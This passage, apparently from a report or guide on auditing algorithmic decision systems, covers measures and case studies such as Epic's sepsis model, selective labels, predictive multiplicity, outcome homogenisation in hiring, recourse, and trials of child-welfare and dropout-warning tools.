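Precision is only 11% because fraud is rare. The agency could truthfully say that its model classifies 89.4% of people correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

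The model does better than chance. If the agency picked 1,100 people at random, it would catch about 22 who were committing fraud, and with the model it catches 120. That may be good enough if a clerk then spends ten minutes comparing two records for each person flagged. It is much harder to defend if the agency stops people's payments until they prove their innocence. So an auditor can't judge the model's validity without knowing what the agency does to the people the model flags.

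The auditor also needs an absolute standard, because comparing groups doesn't provide one. Suppose a regulator required at least half of the flags to be correct. To catch the same 120 people, the model could then wrongly flag at most 120 others, or 1.2% of the innocent.

### What happened to the Epic sepsis model?

Vendors often advertise a model's AUC, or area under the curve, which hides this problem. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how rare fraud is, so the fraud model's flag has an AUC of 0.75 even though 89% of the people it flags are innocent.

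Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model. In 2021 the physician Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test on data from outside the model's development, and found an AUC of 0.63. Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after this study and the news coverage that followed.

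Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version, and 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the accuracy of several of Epic's prediction tools in outside tests was highly variable and lower than the company had reported.

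In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use at four health systems, over about 227,000 patient visits. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
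|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one on every measure at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 individual alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Hospitals also can't simply copy one another's thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

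Wong and colleagues also ran a fairness audit. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no sign that the model was unusually good or bad for any age group, sex, race or ethnicity. A hospital that read only this audit would not learn how often the alerts were wrong.

The accuracy figures may also be too high. The model can't score patients reliably in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers also counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered lab cultures and antibiotics, which an alert might prompt them to do. This is less of a worry because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

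By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The sepsis researchers could follow patients whether or not the model flagged them. Dana's employer couldn't do the same for the people it rejected. Likewise, a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases them, and an agency usually finds out about fraud only if it investigates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decisions the system is supposed to improve.

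Testing a model only on people with known outcomes can hide its mistakes. Coston and colleagues cite a study of police stops in New York in which error rates were equal among the people the police had stopped but unequal among all city residents. They also cite research on lending in which disparities were much smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

Retraining on the same data can make matters worse. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts succeeds. The data therefore contains no failures and nobody of the other type, so the most extreme version of the model always looks best.

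Even when the institution sees the outcome, it may have already changed it. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that trusted the model might have stopped giving them that care.

**Assuming that similar people have similar outcomes.** Auditors often assume that two people with the same records have the same chance of success, whether or not the institution accepted them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls this selection on observables. They can then give extra weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. The method fails if the decision-maker used information that isn't in the records. For example, a judge might detain only one of two defendants with identical files because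 that defendant threatened a witness in court.

**Random exploration.** The institution can also accept or investigate a few people at random, whatever their score. The benefits agency could check 500 of the 8,900 people its model did not flag. The selection has to be random, the check has to reveal the truth, and the sample has to be large. The model missed 80 cases of fraud, so 500 checks would find four or five on average, but by chance they could easily find anywhere from one to nine. The agency's estimate of the number missed could then be anywhere from 18 to 160. Random checks also burden innocent people, and a court can't release defendants at random if some of them may be dangerous.

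Because some judges release more people than others, an auditor can test whether a model chooses better than a strict judge. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to a lenient judge, who releases 900 defendants, and another 1,000 to a strict judge, who releases 600. The auditor takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 300 the model scored as riskiest, leaving 600 people whose outcomes are all known. If 12% of them reoffended, compared with 15% of the people the strict judge released, the model chose better at the same release rate.

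This comparison works only if the judges receive similar cases and affect reoffending only by deciding whom to release. For instance, if the lenient judge also sets stricter bail conditions, the comparison is misleading. The auditor also learns nothing about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

**Bounds.** An auditor who doesn't want to make such assumptions can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them reoffend. The reoffending rate for all 1,000 would be 12% if none of the 400 detained people would have reoffended, and 52% if all of them would have. The range is always as wide as the share of people with unknown outcomes, so it is most useful when that share is small. The auditor can narrow the range by assuming that the detained people are at least as risky on average as the released ones, which raises the lower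 limit to 20%.

Even wide bounds can sometimes show that a better system exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) derives a test for whether a system could be on the frontier of accuracy and equal selection rates. If the system fails, the paper shows how to construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. A plaintiff looking for a less discriminatory alternative would find this very useful. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and the software and real-world applications are still in development.

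**Expert judgement.** Some outcomes can never be observed, because a treatment decision can prevent doctors from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery and uses experts' estimates for these patients. It evaluates them separately from patients with known outcomes, which is sensible because the experts may share the assumptions of the doctors who made the original decisions.

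### Seven recurring flaws

Some researchers think these problems are so common that the burden of proof should change. Wang and colleagues, in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examined systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. They identified seven flaws:

- **Good predictions can lead to poor decisions.** A student may be likely to drop out because they are moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
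- **The target is not what the institution cares about.** Arrests are not the same as crimes, for example.
- **The training data doesn't match the people being scored.** HireVue, for instance, trained its hiring models on people whom employers had already hired.
- **Social outcomes are hard to predict.** A simple model with two inputs was almost as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- **Errors fall unequally on different groups.** Adjusting the model does nothing about the conditions that cause their base rates to differ.
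- **Proper appeals are expensive.** Paying for them reduces the savings that made automation attractive.
- **People adapt to the system.** COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to send them a message, and it isn't hard to guess the safe answer.

Wang and colleagues looked for each of the seven flaws in eight prominent systems and reported at least some evidence in all 56 cases. In 34 of them, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, coming from a closely related system or from the researchers' own analysis. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, the evidence for all seven flaws was of this kind. They attribute the gaps partly to vendors' secrecy, which is plausible. But they drew up the list from past controversies and chose systems with serious consequences, so their results don't show how common the flaws are in ordinary systems.

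In a 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called this whole category of systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they wrote instead that the flaws cause it "to fail on its own terms". They propose that developers should have to show how a system avoids the flaws, rather than leaving critics to prove harm each time, and they provide 27 questions for this purpose. This seems reasonable for fraud investigations and pretrial detention, where the subjects have no choice and a mistake can be severe. Whether the law should let a regulator refuse deployment on these grounds is a separate matter.

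### People predict badly too

One reply is that human judgement has most of the same flaws. A manager who hires on instinct also relies on rough signs of ability, never learns how rejected applicants would have done, and can be fooled by a well-rehearsed interview. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and add that it doesn't require people to state their goals even vaguely.

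People may predict less accurately than the system. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 56 years of research comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas, and found the formulas somewhat more accurate on average. In the new Epic study, when the model correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics, depending on the hospital. The study did not test whether the earlier warnings helped patients.

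The healthcare cost case also supports this reply. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions and could have corrected the tool's bias. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Changing the target variable was easier than changing how hundreds of doctors make decisions.

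But a particular model may be inaccurate even if formulas are accurate on average. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice experience, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. *Psychological AI* makes the same comparison and describes a simpler approach, in which designers select a few inputs and round their weights. Staff could calculate such a score by hand and explain it to the person it affects.

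An auditor should compare a complex model with the staff's judgement and with a short formula, using the same cases and the same outcome measure. If the formula predicts about as well as the model, the deployer has little reason to buy a model that nobody outside the vendor can inspect. If nothing predicts the outcome well, Wang and colleagues suggest that the institution could set a minimum standard and choose by lottery among the people who meet it. They accept that a lottery would suit college places or research grants better than bail.

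## Which harms leave no gap between groups?

A system can select every group at the same rate and with equal accuracy, yet still harm particular people. It may reject someone whom an equally good model would have accepted, reject the same person for every job they apply for, or leave them no way to change the result. It may also disadvantage people who share something that no law protects, such as the browser they use. To find these harms, an auditor has to track what happens to individuals and test the model itself.

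### Equally accurate models that disagree

A vendor that chooses among equally accurate models to reduce a disparity also decides which individuals succeed, because the models make different predictions about some people. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call these conflicting predictions predictive multiplicity. In their example, a model classifies 100 people using two yes-or-no facts about each.

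| Facts that are true | People | Actual outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Only the second | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only the first | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model is wrong about 25 people, the fewest possible for a model that just adds up weighted facts. The 25 are different for each model, so everyone's prediction depends on which model the developer happens to pick.

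Marx and colleagues propose two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, which is 100% here. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competing model, which is 50%.

To calculate ambiguity, a computer searches for the most accurate model that gives each person the opposite prediction, using a separate search for each person. The person counts as ambiguous if this model's error rate is within a set margin of the best model's. With a margin of one percentage point, models trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data had an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. Across eight datasets about rearrests and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

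More accurate models leave less room for disagreement. If two models give opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, one of them must be wrong, so

discrepancy ≤ 2e + m

where e is the best model's error rate and m is the margin. The best COMPAS model was wrong 32.7% of the time, so a competitor could in theory disagree with it about 66% of people. If the best model were wrong only 5% of the time, the limit would be 11%.

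Many systems produce scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts the two measures by counting people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. The auditor should choose that amount by considering the threshold, because a change of 0.02 would have put Dana on the shortlist.

### Retraining the model 101 times

An auditor can also look for arbitrary decisions by retraining the vendor's model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, set aside a group of people for testing and draw a new training set at random from the remaining records. The new set is as large as the original, but some records appear in it several times and others not at all. They train a model on the new set, record its predictions for the test group, and repeat this until they have 101 models.

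They then calculate each person's self-consistency, which is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, agree about that person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × n₁ × n₀ / [n × (n − 1)]

where n is the number of models, n₁ is the number that predict yes and n₀ is the number that predict no. If 80 of the 101 models shortlisted Dana and 21 rejected her, her self-consistency would be 0.67. If all the models agreed, it would be 1, and if they split almost evenly, it would be about 0.5.

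On the COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the prediction was close to a coin toss. The pattern was almost identical for the two racial groups Cooper and colleagues compared, so comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

Arbitrariness isn't always spread so evenly. Marx and colleagues found that 72.9% of African Americans in the COMPAS data had ambiguous predictions of violent crime, compared with 37.2% of white people.

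The auditor can calculate self-consistency without knowing what happened to the people in the test group. A high value doesn't mean the prediction is right, because all 101 models may make the same mistake. Retraining can also miss ambiguity. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models on the COMPAS data with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10%, compared with 44% from the exhaustive search.

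Cooper and colleagues suggest that a system should make no prediction about people whose self-consistency is below a chosen level, such as 0.75. On an income dataset, the predictions it withheld would have been wrong close to 40% of the time, and the error rate for everyone else fell from 17% to 8%. On the COMPAS data, though, the system would have withheld almost half its predictions, so a court might reasonably question whether it needs the tool.

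They also found that gaps in error rates between groups mostly disappeared when they combined many models. Some disparities in a single model may therefore be accidents of training. But a deployer normally uses a single model, so an accidental disparity still affects people.

### The same rejection from ten employers

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions are not usually a moral concern in themselves. If an employer picks between two equally good candidates on a whim, the rejected candidate suffers little harm if the next employer decides independently. But they worry that many institutions may use the same algorithm, or different ones built on the same data, and arbitrarily exclude someone from a wide range of opportunities.

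Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten employers, and every employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, about one applicant will be rejected everywhere (0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%). If they all use one model that always gives the same person the same result, 500 applicants will be rejected everywhere. Each employer selects 50% of applicants in both cases, and if it also selects 50% of every group, all the impact ratios are 1.0.

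Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it by comparing the actual share of people whom everyone fails with the share expected by chance:

homogenisation = share failed by every system / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

where f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems. A value of 1 is what chance would produce. For the ten employers with the shared model, it is 0.5 / 0.5¹⁰, or 512.

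The systems don't have to be identical for this to happen. In one experiment, researchers trained models to predict people's employment, income and health insurance, using either the same people's records for all three tasks or different people's records for each. Error rates were nearly the same either way, but models trained on shared data generally failed the same people more often. The effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and in the image tests it produced less homogenisation than training each model from scratch.

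Commercial systems from competing vendors also tend to fail on the same cases. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied systems that recognise speech, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, Microsoft's product got 21.7% of the recordings wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. All three failed on the same 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their mistakes were independent. The overlap exceeded chance on all eleven datasets.

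Improving one product did little for the cases that every product got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the mistakes that a vendor could have fixed, but only 10% of the ones it did fix.

Some of this overlap may exist because certain recordings are hard for anyone to understand. Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another. On a set of skin images, dermatologists' results matched one another more than the models' did. The models' results matched one another more for darker skin than for lighter skin, but the dermatologists' did not.

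### Four million job applications

The best evidence from a real job market comes from pymetrics, a candidate-screening company. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. The researchers counted "not recommended" as a rejection because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

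Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average, so about 3% would have had four rejections if each position had independently rejected that share. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were rejected for all ten. That group is small, but the share of people rejected for every position was higher than chance for every number of applications the researchers examined.

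One likely cause is that pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days. Twelve of the games were also the same for every position. Someone who played badly once could therefore get similar outcomes from many employers during that time. In rarer cases, different employers used exactly the same model.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for every job, and when the researchers simulated applications only to positions that similar applicants had applied for, people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

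For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age, so the companies had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, which weakens the comparison. The researchers had no measure of the pymetrics applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

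A regulator would struggle to act on these findings under discrimination law. The people every employer rejects may have no protected characteristic in common, and the usual reports don't follow an applicant from one employer to the next. Kim and Eisler describe this kind of harm as "convergence rather than skew" and leave it to a separate manuscript, *Artificial Sameness*.

### What if the shared model is right?

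If ten employers use an accurate model and all reject the same unsuitable applicant, they have made ten correct decisions. Being rejected by all of them is sometimes plainly fair. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of someone who wants to work as a lawyer but hasn't passed the bar exam. There may also be more applicants than jobs, so somebody has to miss out.

But few models are accurate enough to give this defence much support. The hiring tool in the earlier example rejected 25% of capable applicants. If ten employers each made mistakes at that rate independently, about one capable applicant in a million would be rejected by all ten. If they all used the same tool, one in four would be rejected by all ten. Employers also have different needs, so an applicant who is wrong for one job may suit another.

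A shared model can make hiring worse even for the employers, and this can happen even when the model is more accurate than each employer's own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Suppose two employers, in random order, each hire one person from a pool of one strong candidate and two equally weak ones.

| Who ranks the candidates | Strong candidate first | Strong candidate second | Strong candidate last |
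|---|---|---|---|
| An employer's own recruiters | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The shared algorithm | 65% | 20% | 15% |

If both employers use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the strong candidate 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first employer gets the strong candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second employer, which has its own independent ranking, gets the strong candidate 70% of the time. Its recruiters rank that person first 60% of the time, and another 10% of the time they rank the person second, behind a weak candidate the first employer has already hired. One of the two employers therefore gets the strong candidate 88% of the time (60% + 40% × 70%).

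Each employer would still choose the algorithm, whatever the other did. If both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of getting the strong candidate, and an employer that went back to its own recruiters would lower its chance to 42.25%. So both keep the algorithm, although each would have a 44% chance if both gave it up.

The loss in this example is small, and such losses may be limited in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in one model of a hiring market and concludes that, in that model, monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. This is somewhat reassuring for employers, but total welfare can be high even when every employer rejects the same people.

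### No way to change the result

Recourse is a person's ability to change an adverse decision by correcting their data, changing something within their control, or appealing. An auditor can test from the model alone whether changing something within the person's control would change the decision.

Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu developed such a test in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). The auditor lists which inputs a person can change, in which direction and by how much. Income can change, for example, but age can't go down. For each rejected person, a computer then searches for a combination of allowed changes that would reverse the decision. For models that add up weighted inputs, the search can prove that no such combination exists.

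Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 50 points:

score = 30 + 10 (for a savings account) + 5 × (years in current job, up to 4) − 15 (for any past default)

| | Omar | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account | No | Yes |
| Years in current job | 2 | 4 |
| Past default | No | Yes |
| Score now | 40 | 45 |
| Score after opening a savings account | 50 | Already has one |
| Highest score within their control | 60 | 45 |

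The lender rejects both. Omar can get a loan by opening a savings account. Beth has a higher score than Omar but no recourse, because she already has the maximum points for everything she can change and the default never expires.

The auditor reports what share of rejected people are in Beth's position and how difficult the necessary changes are for the others. If 20% of rejected people in every group have no recourse, comparing groups will not reveal the problem. In Beth's case, the lender could fix it by ignoring defaults more than a few years old, if they do little to predict repayment.

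The result depends on what the auditor thinks people can change. Working longer hours may be possible for one applicant but not for another who cares for a parent. Advice can also stop being valid when the vendor retrains the model, and Marx and colleagues warn that equally accurate models may yield contradictory explanations for the same rejection. A higher score also doesn't prove that someone has become a safer borrower, since Omar could open an account and leave it empty. This test doesn't cover whether people can correct wrong data or win an appeal, which depends on the institution's staff and procedures.

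### Groups that no law protects

Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 20% of applicants who use one web browser and 40% of those who use another. Among men, among women and within every racial group, half the applicants use each browser. The tool then shortlists 30% of every group that the auditor checks, so all the published impact ratios are 1.0, even though the ratio between the two sets of browser users is 0.5.

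Equality laws generally protect people on listed grounds, such as sex, race and disability, and browser choice isn't one of them. If a pattern of postcodes stands in for race, disparate impact law could apply, but many patterns match no protected group. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that the law should also protect some of the groups that algorithms create from such patterns. People often don't know that an algorithm has put them in one of these groups, or why, so in practice the group is as hard to leave as one they were born into.

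Wachter is right about the harm, but it's hard to see where this protection would stop. Every selection method disadvantages some group, such as people with no relevant experience, and the law can't forbid them all. Making deployers justify each input would be more practical. An employer can easily explain why experience matters to a warehouse supervisor's job, but would struggle to explain why the applicant's browser does. An auditor can measure the browser's effect by submitting the same application twice from different browsers and comparing the scores.

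### Should some decisions be a lottery?

If a model can't reliably tell two applicants apart, an institution could choose between them at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness sometimes requires this. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a good because they need, deserve or merit it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance. Broome thinks it would be strange for a patient with an only slightly weaker claim to have no chance, so he proposes a lottery that gives better odds to people with stronger claims.

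A lottery can itself be unfair. Suppose one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 1% chance. If the second patient won even a heavily weighted lottery, the first would have good reason to complain. Jain and colleagues accept this objection, which they take from the philosopher Brad Hooker, and propose a partial lottery. An employer with 100 interview places could give 50 to the highest-scoring applicants and allocate the other 50 by a weighted lottery among the next 100 applicants. Dana, who missed the threshold by 0.02, would probably be in the draw.

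In their simulations, a partial lottery like this lowered the selected people's expected quality by about 2%. With more than two institutions, it also cut by over 20% the share of people whom all of them rejected. They then tested the idea on Swiss records, imagining a programme with limited help for people likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery made its selections only 0.8% less accurate.

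The auditor's retrained models could also be used to decide who enters the lottery. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the Swiss data. People selected by all 11 got a place, and those selected by only some entered a lottery, with better odds if more versions selected them. For one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places at random, but the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

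The objection that lotteries are unfair is weak, at least for people near the threshold, because luck has already played a part if a slightly different training set would have reversed the decision. When several employers share the model, the same applicants are unlucky every time. Separate lotteries would give them new chances, but one draw shared by all the employers would recreate the problem. People near the bottom of the shared model's ranking would still miss out everywhere, even with separate draws.

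Human inconsistency is a poor substitute for a lottery, because prejudice can make the same people lose repeatedly. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, because defendants are not competing for a limited number of places and a court must judge each case on its own facts. Where an institution does use a lottery, it should record who entered, each entrant's odds and how it made the draw, so that an auditor can check that staff didn't pick the winners.

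## How can an audit measure what the system does to people?

A score affects people only through what staff do with it. If a school gets an accurate list of students who may drop out and ignores it, it helps nobody. If a benefits office gets an equally accurate list of suspicious claims and stops payment on every claim, innocent people go without money while they clear their names. To measure a system's effects, an auditor has to estimate what would have happened without it, add up the harm to people who are flagged, and ask those people about problems that the records miss.

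### Risk is different from benefit

Predicting that a student will get poor grades can improve those grades only if someone acts on the prediction, for example by arranging tutoring or financial support, as *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out. Even then, the students at greatest risk may not be the ones who would gain most from help.

Suppose a school can tutor 100 students. The 100 at highest risk have a 30% chance of graduating, and tutoring would raise it to 32%. Another 100 have a 60% chance, and tutoring would raise it to 70%. A school that followed a perfectly accurate risk score would tutor the first group and gain two extra graduates, although tutoring the second group would produce ten.

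The causal effect of a system on someone is

effect = outcome with the system − outcome without it

Nobody can observe what happens to the same person both with and without the system. The auditor therefore needs two groups of people who are alike on average, except that staff used the system for only one group.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In a randomised trial, chance decides which group each person joins, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there every weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years.

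From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed teams the scores for randomly chosen families and withheld them for the rest. If someone reported a family again, the family stayed in its original group, so teams never saw a control family's score during the trial. The trial covered 4,681 children. The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the child-protection agency doesn't produce.

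Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups, but when they could see the scores, they investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of the healthier ones. They did not investigate more high-scoring children overall, so they were not simply following the scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation. An auditor who tested only the score's accuracy would have missed both the difference in injuries and the change in which children the teams investigated.

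Grimon and Mills counted every household whose score was available, even if the team never looked at it. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases. Leaving out households whose scores weren't used would have biased the comparison, because teams may have skipped the score in unusual cases.

The trial is strong evidence, but some of its results are fragile. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 5% limit. The researchers had chosen the index's six components in advance, but not how to combine them. The tool's developers handled the random assignment, and the researchers had to adjust their analysis because of a coding error. Only about 4% of the children were Black, too few to determine how the tool affects racial disparities.

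### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Often the system is already in use everywhere, with no control group. If staff treat people differently above and below a threshold, the auditor can compare people just on either side of it, a method called regression discontinuity.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used it to study the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The system estimated each student's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income and race. It then labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. The researchers had predictions and graduation outcomes for about 215,000 students who were in eighth grade (aged about 13 or 14) from 2013 onwards.

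The predictions were fairly good. The AUC, which measures how well a system ranks people, was 0.80. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and under 70% of those labelled high.

To see whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues looked at students near the cut-offs. The cut-off between moderate and high risk was about 0.755, so a student who scored 0.754 was labelled high risk and one who scored 0.756 moderate risk, though the two had nearly the same chance of graduating. The researchers took students within 0.01 of each cut-off, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

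| Change of label | Students near the cut-off | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data is also consistent with no effect. The study would have needed roughly four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size.

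The method measures the label's effect only near a cut-off, so it can't show what the label did for a student with a score of 0.3, which is far from any cut-off. It compares one label with another, so it would miss any benefit or harm that the system brought to everyone. It also assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. If another programme used the same threshold, the auditor couldn't separate the two effects.

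Randomised trials of similar systems found little effect. One involved 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, fewer students were chronically absent in the schools with a warning system, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Schools in the larger trial struggled to put the system into practice, so its weak results may reflect how schools acted on the predictions more than the predictions themselves.

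### Was it better to have the label or not?

Wisconsin's system also ranked students unequally by race. Among students with a graduation rate of about 80%, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.6. A school that offered help first to the students with the lowest scores would have put white students ahead of non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

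This is a disadvantage only if the label brings help. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin say they were shocked to learn that schools received lists with a green, yellow or red prediction beside each student's name. They objected to the risk of a wrong "high risk" label, partly because the system used race. The Markup's reporters also found that the labels might be giving teachers a worse impression of students, according to Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*.

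Whether the label left students better off therefore depends on what their school did next. Nobody can work this out for the state as a whole. Liu and colleagues report that the system ran from 2012 to 2023 without any systematic record of how schools responded to the scores.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed to score individual students at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the full model's group and 68% in the other group. The researchers argue that help that raised the graduation rate by five percentage points would produce about as many extra graduates in either group, because both have plenty of room to improve.

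This is a useful challenge to put to any deployer, but it assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. Starting with schools would also neglect struggling students in good schools. The case for it is still strong in Wisconsin, where five of the more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

### The Allegheny tool with and without its users

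Staff can also change a system's effect by overruling it. In Allegheny County, call screeners have used a tool like Colorado's since 2016 to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The highest scores trigger a recommendation to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to reject it.

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the racial gap in the workers' decisions with the gap that would have resulted if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the corrected shares of children investigated.

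| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's ratings. The comparison isn't exact, because following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. But the ratio between the two groups' investigation rates was also closer to 1 for the workers.

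A technical fault provided more evidence that screeners use their own judgement. For a time, the tool showed some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong.

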